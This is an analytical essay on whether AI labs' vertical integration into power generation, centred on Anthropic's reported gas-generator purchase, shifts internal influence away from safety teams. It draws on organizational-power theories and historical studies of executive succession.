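# Whether AI labs' move into energy supply weakens the influence of their safety teams

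## The question, and how influence can be measured

AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that build the most capable AI models. For years most of them rented computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which owned the buildings and handled the electricity. Several labs now lease or design their own data centres, and some have started to buy power plants. The largest known purchase is by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Financial Times reported on November 8, 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to pay $3.4 billion for gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces.

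The seller, OnePWR Solutions of San Antonio, Texas, had ordered the machines from the manufacturer Caterpillar about two years earlier and then needed money to complete the purchase. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, writes that Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR. In late September it instead took over the orders and the work of installing the machines. It did not buy OnePWR or take on any of its employees. Neither company has confirmed the deal, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, offers some corroboration by citing a memo in which OnePWR's financial adviser described a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed "frontier AI lab".

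A lab that owns generators needs people who can buy gas, manage builders, arrange finance and get permits. Anthropic was advertising for a gas specialist by late November, according to The National's *Anthropic posts $405,000-a-year job for gas specialist* (2026). The question is whether such hires gain authority at the expense of safety teams.

### What safety teams do, and why power is scarce

A safety team is any group in a lab whose main job is to find, reduce or rule on the dangers of the lab's models. Some members test a new model before release, for instance by trying to get its help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others do alignment research, which means working out how to train models that reliably pursue the aims their developers intended. Others build monitors for models already in use, or write the rules on what a lab must do before it releases a model with a given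 ability. All of this takes computing power, and much of it takes time with a model before customers get it. Following the team's advice often costs the lab money, for example when the team recommends holding a release for a month, so the team depends on executives who are willing to listen.

Energy staff deal with a different problem. Chips need a building with power, and although the chips cost more, the building takes longer to get. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) summarizes a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that new power plants, transmission lines and grid connections can take years, and that demand for electricity has grown faster than any of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports a six-year wait for equipment, so a large part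 of what Anthropic bought from OnePWR was its place in the queue.

Running short of computing power is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending, together with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, was the main reason the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

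Permits are a further limit, though the evidence on them is thinner. Many developers now build power plants beside their data centres to serve them directly, which is called on-site or "behind the meter" generation. Hong reports that Anthropic told investors that only some jurisdictions allow this, and that it expects more competition for gas and pipelines in those places. Opposition is also growing. Elon Musk's lab xAI faces a lawsuit over gas turbines at its Memphis site, and the campaign group Climate Power made the same criticism of Anthropic in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), a day after the generator report. It is hard to say how much capacity permits delay. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) classed $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or terminable, but that sum combines missing approvals with suppliers'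 unfinished financing and facilities and ordinary termination rights.

### Four levels of integration

Vertical integration means taking over work that a company used to buy from suppliers. For computing power and electricity it has roughly four levels:

1. Renting cloud computing. The lab pays for the use of chips that a provider owns, houses and powers. Fuel and permits are the provider's concern.
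2. Leasing data centres and placing chips in them. The lab signs for the building early and chooses the chips later, usually with a contractor to run the site.
3. Designing and building sites. The lab picks the land, settles the design, applies for permits and a grid connection, and hires the builders.
4. Owning generation. The lab owns the power plant and has to fuel, maintain and license it.

The boundaries are not sharp in practice, because a tenant can take on an owner's risks by contract. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and houses them in dedicated facilities that others operate. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, require it to pay for capacity even if it goes unused, and pass fuel costs on to it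 without a cap. Anthropic has also guaranteed a landlord's electricity contract for up to $500 million. It therefore needed people who understand gas prices before it owned any generators.

Owning the generators is still a large step for Anthropic. Their reported price is about seven times the $482 million the company spent on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

### The argument in four steps

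The claim that energy work weakens safety teams runs as follows:

1. Power becomes a bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits how fast the lab can grow.
2. The lab takes on energy work itself.
3. People with skills in infrastructure, finance and permitting gain posts and budget.
4. Safety teams lose influence.

No study appears to have traced the whole chain, so the case rests on evidence about individual steps. At Anthropic, the first two steps look well supported, and there are signs of the third. *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Google's head of data-centre design had joined Anthropic, and *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) mentioned Meta's former leader of data-centre construction. But Haranas also named co-founders of OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic was recruiting prominent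 AI people at the same time, and a senior hire in construction may not have any say over models.

The fourth step is the weakest because it doesn't follow from the first three. A lab can add an energy department and leave its safety team as it was. The move into energy might even help the team, because safety experiments compete with paying customers for chips when computing power is short, and new capacity eases that competition.

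The step holds only if something connects the energy staff to the safety team. One possible connection is the time of top executives, who may spend more of it on energy and have less left for safety. Another is fixed spending commitments. Anthropic has about $900 billion of committed spending, meaning payments it has contracted to make whatever its later revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted obligations of this kind with customers' freedom to leave at any time, and warned of pressure on profit margins if demand slows. A month's delay to a new model is harder to accept under those conditions. However, a lab that only rents cloud computing can sign equally rigid contracts, so evidence that fixed commitments weaken safety teams would not show that owning generators does, or that energy staff played any part.

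### Five indicators of influence

Influence means the ability to change what the company decides. Outsiders can rarely watch that happen, and have to rely on indicators.

The reporting line is the chain of managers through which a team's advice reaches the chief executive or board. A shorter chain means fewer people can weaken an objection along the way. But a chief executive may ignore a head of safety who reports to them directly, and a founder may listen to a researcher four levels down. Reorganizations are especially hard to interpret. When a lab breaks up a central safety team and moves its members into product groups, they may lose their independence or get a say earlier than before.

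A safety team's share of staff and computing power is easier to quantify, but also easier to misread. If a safety team grows from 100 people in a company of 1,000 to 200 in a company of 4,000, it doubles in size while its share falls from 10% to 5%. Vertical integration by itself lowers the share in this way, because site managers who used to work for contractors now count as the lab's own staff. A fairer measure compares safety staff with research staff, and computing for safety with computing for research, leaving out the chips that serve customers. Even these categories overlap. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it a better product, so a lab can count the chips used for that training under safety or research.

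Authority to stop or delay a release usually rests on a written policy. At Anthropic, this is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what the company's models can do. Rijo found a new statement in the November filing that Anthropic expects it may "imminently meet" the policy's definition of AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which would bring extra safety rules into force. A safety team's authority under such a rule depends on who judges whether the company has reached the threshold and how easily executives can rewrite the rule beforehand. If nobody has ever used a power to block releases, it could be a strong deterrent or have no practical effect.

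Decisions changed by the safety team come closest to the definition of influence, but they are the hardest to count. The public hears about disputes that leak, but not about faults that engineers fix early because they expect the safety team to object. A lab where this happens often will have few blocked releases to point to. Labs can also overcount, by attributing a delay to caution when a shortage of chips caused it.

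Retention of senior people is the most visible of the five. Safety researchers do quit when they conclude that nobody listens, but they also quit for better pay or to start companies. A stock market listing makes departures harder to interpret, since staff may stay until they can sell their shares and leave soon after, whatever they think of the company's conduct. The useful comparison is between the departure rates of senior safety staff and other senior researchers at the same lab, though it doesn't account for those who stay and stop objecting.

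If a safety team loses authority or has its objections repeatedly overruled, that is serious evidence that its influence has weakened, even if its headcount is rising. A fall in its share of the lab's staff is very little evidence on its own.

### Rival explanations

Even if safety teams clearly lost influence, that would not show that the energy work caused it, because other things were changing at the labs in the same years.

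Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, from $1,382 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, by Rijo's account of the filing. A company growing that fast needs many more people in sales and product management, and they will want a say over release dates. If this growth weakens safety teams, they should also lose influence at labs that only rent their computing power, and commercial staff should gain more influence than construction staff.

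Going public could also explain a loss of influence by safety teams. Anthropic filed to sell shares on October 26, 2026, and by November 24 they were trading below the offer price, as The National reported. A listing brings in finance staff, lawyers and shareholders who watch quarterly results. Its effects should appear mostly around the filing, regardless of when the lab signed energy contracts, and should not appear at labs that stay private.

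Competition also puts pressure on labs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the share filing as an admission that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. He also concludes that the company will take most measures to slow development only if the whole industry does. This pressure should be worst just after a rival releases a strong model, and should affect every lab regardless of who owns the generators.

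Founders' own preferences may outweigh all of these. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later quoted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". The generator deal came less than a year later, so founders' control is a better guide than such statements to what a lab will build. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held for the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders with that much control could protect or neglect a safety team regardless of how much the lab builds. If founders are the cause, labs with similar energy holdings but different founders should treat their safety teams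 differently.

At Anthropic, these explanations are almost impossible to separate by date because the generator deal, the quarter of twelvefold growth and the share filing all fall within about five weeks of one another. A drop in the safety team's influence that autumn would fit any of the explanations, so much of the evidence has to come from comparisons with other labs, and with older industries where such changes came years apart.

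## What theories of power inside organizations predict

Research on power between departments bears on the last two steps of the argument: whether energy staff gain posts and budget, and whether safety teams lose influence as a result. Much of it goes back to a 1964 book for which the sociologist Michel Crozier studied factories of the French state tobacco monopoly.

### The workers who could repair the machines

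In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his book, Crozier describes factories of up to 400 people in which rules settled almost everything. Headquarters set output targets and pay for all the factories at once, usually after long negotiations with the unions. When a job opened, it went to the longest-serving volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the newest worker had to take it. The director could not hire, dismiss or promote anyone.

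The machines often broke down, and no rule could prevent it. A serious breakdown meant moving operators to other machines, and every move raised questions of seniority. Only the maintenance workers had the skill to deal with breakdowns, which gave them considerable power on the shop floor, though it was hidden and unofficial.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the same book, Crozier concludes more generally that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over everyone it affects, and that they have more power when such sources are few. The maintenance workers were therefore powerful partly because the rest of the factory was predictable.

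Evidence from other French factories suggests that frequent breakdowns alone did not give maintenance departments power. Chatzis's *Rationalizing maintenance activities within French industry during the Trente Glorieuses (1945-75)* describes firms whose maintenance departments were overwhelmed with repairs. Yet a co-founder of the maintenance heads' association recalled the job as that of a dogsbody at the beck and call of manufacturing. Engineers in these firms also wanted to plan repairs and log each machine's faults, which would have made individual know-how easier to replace.

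An AI lab is more like these firms than like the tobacco monopoly, because it faces uncertainty about research results, rivals, chips, security and regulation as well as energy. By Crozier's reasoning, energy staff, who control only one of these uncertainties, should gain less power than the maintenance workers did.

The tobacco factories also show that outsiders can easily misjudge who has power. When Crozier asked which job mattered most to running the factory, only 2% of production workers named the maintenance workers, while 29% named the director. The question was about importance rather than power, but the result is a reason to be careful about inferring power from job titles and staff surveys at labs.

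### Strategic contingencies

David Hickson, a British researcher then setting up a team at the University of Alberta, learned of Crozier's idea from a footnote in a textbook. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the five-person team combined it with the work of two other writers, then looked for companies in which to test the result.

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, attribute a department's power to three variables in combination:

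- **Coping with uncertainty:** how well the department deals with unpredictable events, so that others can carry on with their work.
- **Centrality:** how many other departments depend on its work, and how soon they would have to stop without it.
- **Substitutability:** how easily someone else, inside or outside the company, could do the work. The easier this is, the less power the department has.

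A strategic contingency is an uncertainty that other departments depend on one department to handle. A department's power depends on a combination of factors, so it can be strong on one and still have little power. A payroll office, for example, is central because everyone notices when salaries stop, but its work is predictable and many outside firms offer the same service.

Clark (1978), in *Theorising organisational power and politics*, points out that the theory doesn't specify how central or how hard to replace a department must be to have power. This is a serious weakness when the theory is applied to labs, because anyone who already knows which department won a dispute can find a reason to call that department central. A fair test requires rating the departments before knowing who won.

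Hinings and colleagues (1974) tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories. They chose these sites because each had the same easily understood departments, which made them simple to compare. Hickson, who took part, later wrote that the results were clear. The results are less certain to carry over to an AI lab, where departments change much faster and the boundaries between research, product and safety are often vague.

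Later tests gave more mixed results. Irit Cohen and Ran Lachman (1988) studied 27 units in nine Israeli health clinics. Units that coped with uncertainty and worked with many other units had more power, but substitutability had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for those two variables. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. The results partly supported a modified theory, in which the effect of the original variables depends on how far a department controls contingencies that matter to other departments.

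In an earlier study, the sociologist Charles Perrow, as quoted in *Power within organizations* (2012), began from the view that research had concentrated on power between individuals and neglected power between departments. He had staff in twelve industrial firms rank their departments by power, and sales usually came first. According to Clark, Perrow explained this by saying that sales absorbs most of the uncertainty about customers. Clark objects that such rankings measure what people believe about power. Still, AI labs also depend on customers, so their commercial staff may compete more strongly with safety teams for influence than their energy staff do.

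Together, these studies give moderate support to the third step. If energy is a serious problem for a lab, the people who can solve it will probably gain influence. The studies provide much less evidence on the fourth step, because they compare departments with one another and don't follow what happens to one department when another becomes more powerful.

### Resource dependence and the university budget

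Resource dependence, a related theory summarized in *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013), holds that outside organizations have power over a company if they control resources vital to its operation. The company then looks for ways to reduce or absorb that pressure. For example, a lab that buys generators depends less on the local utility, though it still depends on its gas supplier.

According to Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory*, uncertainty in a company's surroundings changes who has power inside it, which affects which executives it appoints and removes, and those executives change what the company does. Evidence for the link to executives comes from research on the backgrounds of chief executives. The best-known evidence on internal power comes from a university.

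Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who developed the theory, studied whether powerful academic departments received more money than their work justified. They measured power by interviewing department heads and by counting each department's representatives on major university committees. The two measures correlated well enough that Pfeffer and Salancik thought researchers could study power from records alone. More powerful departments received a larger share of the budget, even after controlling for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Their budgets also depended less on workload and student demand.

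Salancik, Pfeffer and colleagues examined the sources of this power in a companion paper from 1974, cited here in its Chinese edition, *高校组织决策中的权力基础和运用* (2019). They report that a department's power was most closely correlated with its ability to win outside grants and contracts, with national prestige and the relative size of its graduate programme close behind. The correlations don't show which caused which. Grants may bring power, but a department that already has prestige and good committee seats is also better placed to win grants.

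The same paper found that power mattered most in allocating graduate fellowships, the scarcest and most critical resource, and was unrelated to who received summer faculty fellowships, the least scarce and least critical. *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making* (Hills and Mahoney, 1978) likewise found that coalition politics was easiest to see when resources were relatively scarce.

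Energy staff at an AI lab secure something others need, as staff who win grants do, but they don't bring in money. Commercial staff and fundraisers do, so under resource dependence theory, they have at least as strong a claim to influence.

The other consequence is more favourable to safety teams. If power matters most when a resource is scarce, a weak safety team does worst when research and product groups are competing for chips. An energy team that ends the shortage would make the safety team's weakness matter less. Energy staff could then gain influence while the safety team gets more of the computing power it wants.

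### A worked example

The scores below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these variables at a lab. They run from 1 to 5, and the column "hard to replace" reverses substitutability so that a higher score always adds to a team's power. In the last situation, electricity is still scarce, but the law also requires the safety team to approve each release.

| Situation | Team | Coping with uncertainty | Centrality | Hard to replace | Product |
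|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Power is scarce | Energy | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| | Safety | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Suppliers lease out sites with power | Energy | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| | Safety | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Power is scarce and the law requires a safety sign-off | Energy | 5 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| | Safety | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |

The theory combines the variables but gives no formula for doing so. Multiplying them is one reasonable choice, because a very low score on one variable then greatly lowers the result. Adding them gives 13 against 8, 7 against 8, and 13 against 12, so each comparison has the same leader as under multiplication, but by a much smaller margin.

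When power is scarce, the energy team deals with the lab's most urgent uncertainty, and few outsiders could do its work. Once suppliers lease out sites with power, the team's centrality stays at 4 because the lab still needs just as much electricity. Its other scores fall because the suppliers handle the queues, permits and construction. They fall only if the lease moves the uncertainty to the supplier. Some of Anthropic's contracts pass fuel costs on to it without a cap, so the lab keeps part of that uncertainty.

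The legal requirement raises the safety team's centrality to 5 because no release can go ahead without a signature. How much power the team gains depends on who is allowed to sign. If any accredited outside firm could sign, the team's score for being hard to replace would fall to 1 and its total to 20. If the law required a named officer inside the lab to sign, that score would rise to 5 and the total to 100.

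Cohen and Lachman's result is a reason to be cautious about the leasing case. Without the substitutability column, the energy team would lead the safety team 20 to 6 when power is scarce and would keep a small lead, 8 to 6, even after leasing became easy. With the legal requirement, the two teams would tie at 20.

The safety team scores 18 in both of the first two situations, so the theory predicts no change in its ability to do its own work. The theory does predict a large change in the safety team's power relative to the energy team, but this matters only if the two teams want different things, or if executives give one team's requests less attention because of the other's.

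### Criticality, budgets and fading power

On this theory, people gain power when they can secure a critical input that few others can, whatever its share of the budget. A lab may spend as much on electricity before a shortage as during it, yet depend on its energy staff only during the shortage. The $3.4 billion price of Anthropic's generators is therefore weak evidence that the people who run them will be powerful. The six-year wait for equipment is better evidence, because it shows how hard it would be to secure electricity another way.

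The theory also predicts that the energy team's influence will fade when the shortage ends or when contractors can do the work. If a lab's energy executives kept gaining authority long after power capacity became easy to lease, that would be evidence against the theory.

There is good reason, however, to expect this power to fade slowly. Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, argue that political contests tend to give power to people who can deal with an organization's real problems, but that formal authority, rules and central control tend to shield the organization from those problems. An energy chief who has gained a seat on the committee that approves investments may therefore keep it after the shortage ends.

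Job grades can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* found that how much a department's power affected its success in job evaluations depended on the power attached to its posts. A team that wins senior grades during a shortage has an advantage in later arguments.

Safety teams can use formal authority in the same way. If a team gets a written right to delay releases while executives are worried about a particular danger, that right may last after the executives' attention moves elsewhere, provided they can't easily rewrite it.

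### How safety teams could lose or gain

Safety teams could lose influence most directly because energy work takes up executives' attention. But executives can delegate this work, and a competent energy team may save them time. The effect should therefore be greatest after a lab has started building but before it has hired people to manage the work.

Moving into energy supply could also weaken safety teams more slowly, by changing who sits on the board. A board that approves power plants and 20-year contracts will want members who understand finance and infrastructure. Unless the board grows, they will take seats that people with knowledge of AI safety might have filled. Pfeffer and Salancik used committee seats as a measure of power, which suggests that board membership is worth tracking. At Anthropic, much would depend on whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses as directors.

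The cost of delay could matter more than either, and it changes on a different timetable. Suppose a lab pays $900 million a month for computing capacity, and a third of it will stand idle until a new model attracts customers. If the safety team holds that model back for a month, the lab pays $300 million for idle capacity. But when capacity is short, existing models can use all the chips, so the delay costs only the extra revenue the new model would have earned.

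The energy team should therefore be most powerful during a shortage. Fixed payments should put the most pressure on the safety team after the shortage, if the lab has built more than it needs. A study limited to the months when energy staff were gaining posts could miss this later, more serious effect.

Of the ways safety teams could gain, having more computing power to share is the most closely tied to energy work. The university studies suggest that allocation becomes less political as resources become less scarce. Still, a lab may give all its new capacity to customers and training runs, and larger models may need more testing than the extra chips can support. The safety team therefore benefits only if its computing power grows faster than its workload.

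A safety team could gain power if regulators' rules were important and hard to interpret. Clark describes a similar source of power in a study by the sociologist Fred Goldner of a company department that negotiated with unions, interpreted the resulting agreements and handled grievances. Operations managers depended on the department because its staff persuaded them that the agreements' clauses could not be taken literally. Lawyers could gain this power instead of the safety team, particularly if the regulator cared more about paperwork than about how models behaved.

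Public consent for new sites looks like the weakest of these routes. A lab that wants to build near a town needs a good reputation, and its safety team might help with that. But the objections to xAI's and Anthropic's gas plants concern pollution, which a team that tests AI models cannot reduce. Environmental and community-relations staff are likely to gain much more influence from local opposition.

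### Who decides what is critical?

In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Stewart Clegg argues that the 1971 theory explains influence among managers but takes for granted the wider context of power in which they compete. This objection is more fundamental than doubts about how to measure the theory's variables. The theory starts from a set of critical problems and explains influence by who can solve them, but it doesn't account for who made those problems critical or why other questions never come up.

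An electricity shortage is critical at a lab because the lab has decided to grow faster than it can obtain electricity. A lower growth target would make the energy team less important even if the grid stayed the same. The people who set the target therefore have a kind of power that the scored example leaves out. A safety team might win every argument about release dates without ever being heard on whether the lab should train the next model.

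Crozier's figures fit Clegg's objection quite well. A third of the maintenance workers rejected the principle of assigning jobs by seniority, compared with a fifth of production workers. Despite their power on the shop floor, the maintenance workers worked under the same seniority rules as everyone else. The figures don't show whether these workers ever tried to change the rules, so this evidence is only suggestive.

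Research on executives supports part of the argument more firmly. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* found that executives had high power if they dealt with their industry's main requirement. Within each industry, power also depended on who handled the problems created by the company's own strategy. O'Byrne's case studies found that a department's power depended partly on its closeness to the leader and on what the leader signaled was critical. The environment limits what a company can treat as critical, but leaders have some choice.

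Clegg's approach has its own problem, which is that when an issue never comes up, it is hard to tell from outside whether powerful people have kept it off the agenda or nobody thinks it matters. Clegg tried to uncover the unspoken assumptions by analysing conversations on a building site that its own staff regarded as failing. Clark thought Clegg's questions were more valuable than his answers.

The best available test for labs is to compare companies that face a similar shortage of electricity but have different leaders or growth targets. If their energy teams gained similar authority, the shortage itself would be the more likely explanation. If those gains differed widely, it would make more sense to look at the people who set the targets.

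## Studies of who reaches the top when a company's main problem changes

The people who set a lab's growth target decide much of what counts as critical, so their career backgrounds matter. Sociologists have traced the careers of US corporate leaders across most of the twentieth century, when the main problem facing large companies changed more than once. Their work is the best available evidence on the third step of the argument, that people with a newly important skill gain senior posts.

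### From manufacturing to sales to finance

Sociologist Neil Fligstein's 1987 article *The Intraorganizational Power Struggle* covers the 100 largest US companies outside finance from 1919 to 1979. Fligstein classified each company's president by the part of the business where they had built their career. Early in the century, most presidents were founders or had come up through manufacturing. Sales and marketing people became dominant in the middle decades, and finance people gained on them from the 1950s. Fligstein attributed the rise of finance to changes in companies' strategy and structure, to antitrust law, and to imitation of similar companies.

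A separate survey from the middle of this period loosely fits the pattern. *The Path to the Top* (Cappelli and Hamori, 2004) describes Lloyd Warner and James Abegglen's 1953 study of about 8,300 executives, 34% of whom had started in sales or as clerks and 14% in production. But these were first jobs, and the 34% doesn't separate sales staff from clerks.

The move from sales to finance shows how a group can help create the demand for its own skills. *Le triomphe du directeur financier* (Zorn, 2003) traces the move to the Celler-Kefauver Act of 1950, which restricted companies from buying others in related lines of business. Finance managers responded by proposing that companies grow by buying firms in unrelated industries and managing them like a portfolio of investments. They told boards and investors that this was the future and that they were the best people to run it. *The Transformation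 of Corporate Control* (Fligstein, 1993) likewise gives government policy more weight than market forces.

An energy team at a lab has a similar opportunity. A lab that is short of electricity has a reason to secure more, but it could lease sites that already have power. The team gains most if it persuades executives that the lab should build and own its power supply.

The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that companies made the same changes because the new ways of running themselves worked better. If he was right, energy executives should gain posts at labs that need them and lose those posts when the need passes. If imitation explains a large part of the changes, a lab with plenty of leased power might still appoint an energy chief because its rivals have one.

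Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A companion study, *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (Fligstein, 2000), examined why companies reorganized into separate product divisions under a central headquarters. Companies were more likely to do so if their president came from sales or finance, if they made a range of products, or if others in their industry had already reorganized. So finance presidents helped create the kind of company in which finance skills were most useful. Similarly, a lab's leaders may hire infrastructure executives because they have already decided to build, and those executives may then argue for building more.

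### How long finance kept its hold

Ocasio and Kim (1999), in *The circulation of corporate control*, studied the backgrounds of 275 new chief executives at large US manufacturing companies between 1981 and 1992. Studying new appointments makes sense because a sitting chief executive's background may reflect a problem the company had ten years earlier. Ocasio and Kim found that chief executives from finance backgrounds were becoming obsolete, and that the conditions that had favoured them had changed.

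Ocasio and Kim treat each appointment as both a contest for the job and an argument over what the company should be doing. They found that this added to explanations based on strategic contingencies and imitation without replacing them. They also concluded that ideas about how to run a company are more like styles than fixed institutions. The ideas differ between industries, people dispute them, and they go out of favour.

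By this evidence, finance people had an advantage for about 30 years and then began to lose it. Salancik and Pfeffer argued that formal authority can protect a group once the company needs that group less, which may be why the advantage lasted so long. Energy executives who gain power during a shortage could also lose their advantage eventually, but 30 years would be long enough to shape many decisions about AI.

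Zorn disputes part of this, reading Ocasio and Kim as implying that the financial way of running companies had almost disappeared. Zorn argues that it had instead taken a new form, citing the spread of a different post, the chief financial officer.

### The rise of the chief financial officer

Zorn followed 429 large listed US companies in 22 industries from 1963 to 2000, including companies that failed or started up during that period. For each year, he checked a directory of executives to see whether each company had a chief financial officer and whether it had a chief operating officer, who runs daily business.

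No company in the sample had a chief financial officer before the late 1960s, and a decade later 8% did. Chief financial officers became more common than chief operating officers in the mid-1980s. By 2000, more than 80% of the companies had a chief financial officer and only about a third had a chief operating officer. The chief financial officer had become the usual second-in-command.

A change in accounting rules seems to have started the rapid growth in the number of finance chiefs. In the late 1970s, when inflation was high, regulators began requiring large companies to report what it would cost to replace their assets at current prices. One early study found that this cut reported pre-tax profits by 19% on average, but the studies as a whole were inconclusive. The business press still treated the rules as a serious threat. Gary Wilson, the finance chief of the hotel company Marriott,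 argued in 1980 that someone had to translate the accountants' language for top management, and that a finance chief was the best person to do it.

The threat could affect who gained posts even if it was smaller than executives believed. Energy staff at a lab could likewise gain posts because executives think electricity is the main limit on growth, even if the main limit turns out to be chips or customers.

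Finance chiefs kept gaining influence after the inflation ended, but for a different reason. From the mid-1980s, large investors and stock analysts followed companies' results more closely, and chief executives wanted a deputy who could manage investors' and analysts' expectations. Zorn therefore gives much less weight than Fligstein to struggles between groups of managers. In Zorn's account, chief executives themselves promoted finance managers in response to outside investors' preferences, expressed through the stock market. This suggests that at a lab that has just listed its shares, the finance chief may gain more influence than the head of energy, regardless of who owns the generators.

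Zorn's figures are descriptive and show how common posts were, not how much power they carried. Some companies may have given their treasurer a grander title and changed little else. Zorn thinks the titles did reflect a real transfer of responsibility, and the decline of the chief operating officer post supports that. Doron (2019), in *Bookkeeper-Controller-CFO*, begins with the 1933 Securities Act, which listed the chief accounting officer among the people who could be liable for false statements to investors. In Doron's account, accounting and finance chiefs had already reached senior management by the late 1970s. If personal liability gave these officers more influence, a law that made a named safety officer answerable for a release might do the same.

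The finance chief's rise also had a downside. Before the 1960s, the treasurer kept the books and prepared the tax returns. By the 1990s, many finance chiefs were the chief executive's partner in growth, and some, including Andrew Fastow at Enron, became notorious for accounting fraud. In 2003, the former regulator Arthur Levitt told a conference of finance chiefs that their job was to be the one who says no. A safety team could similarly gain rank as it becomes more useful to the product while becoming less willing to object, and anyone measuring influence by counting posts would record this as a gain.

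### Finance backgrounds today

SF Magazine found that 16.2% of the chief executives of US companies in the S&P 1500 in 2022 had previously held a finance or accounting post, such as finance chief or controller. It also cites a review of 674 large companies by the recruitment firm Crist Kolder, which found that the share of sitting chief executives appointed from the post of finance chief rose from 5.3% to 8.4% in ten years. These figures are not comparable with Fligstein's because his use a different set of companies and a different definition.

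Finance chiefs are also taking over some of the chief operating officer's work. Fortune (2025) gives PayPal and Salesforce as examples of companies that have combined the two jobs.

Chief executives with finance backgrounds were significantly more common in utilities and transport, and less common at fast-growing companies. SF Magazine suggests that financial skills are easier to apply where a company has predictable income and physical assets, while companies with uncertain income and intangible assets may value technical expertise more. An AI lab still looks much more like a fast-growing technology company than a utility, although owning generators and signing 20-year contracts would reduce the difference a little. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show that a company's leadership changes after it buys a power plant.

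### When an industry's aims change

Publishers are a closer comparison to AI labs than manufacturers are, because publishers depended heavily on specialists' judgment. Thornton and Ocasio (1999) studied executive succession at publishers of college textbooks and scholarly books. They used interviews and historical records to show that the industry had moved from an editorial outlook to a market one. They then tested whether the causes of succession had changed too, using event-history models, which estimate how the chance of an event depends on earlier conditions.

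Under the editorial outlook, publishing executives concentrated on relationships between authors and editors and on internal growth, and succession depended on the organization's size and structure. Under the market outlook, they concentrated on competition for resources and growth by acquisition, and succession depended on the product market and the market in which companies buy one another.

Researchers at an AI lab are in a position somewhat like the editors'. If a lab's leaders come to see their main task as obtaining power and chips, a reputation for good scientific judgment may protect an executive less than it used to. That would hurt safety leaders who rely on such a reputation, even if nobody meant to weaken them.

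Takeovers may explain much of the change in publishing, since new owners often want their own managers, and founders with voting control are less exposed to takeovers. The publishing case also did not involve vertical integration, so it supports the rival explanation, commercial growth, at least as well as the one about energy.

Donald Hambrick's *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* links executives' power to dealing with their industry's main requirement, either through the department they ran or through the outside developments they followed. A finance chief or head of research who learns enough about electricity could therefore gain the influence that would otherwise go to a newly hired energy executive. Influence might shift toward energy without any change in senior staff. Similarly, a chief scientist who follows safety closely could advocate for it more effectively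 than a head of safety who has less access. The link may also arise because powerful executives are assigned the most important problems.

### Decades, not years

Most of these changes took far longer than the labs' energy build-out has lasted, but the shift towards hiring chief executives from outside was faster. Stimpson (2023), in *The Corporation's Center Cannot Hold*, followed 317 of the largest listed US companies from 1950 to 2015 and found that they rarely hired outsiders as chief executive before 1990, then did so much more often within a decade. Rising losses explained about 30% of the increase.

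| Change | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Finance presidents gain on sales presidents (Fligstein) | 1950 to 1979 | 30 years |
| Companies with a chief financial officer go from 8% to over 80% (Zorn) | Late 1970s to 2000 | Over 20 years |
| Finance chief executives lose ground in manufacturing (Ocasio and Kim) | 1981 to 1992 | 12 years |
| Outside hires become much more common (Stimpson) | 1990s | 10 years |
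| Chief executives appointed from finance chief go from 5.3% to 8.4% (SF Magazine) | To 2023 | 10 years |

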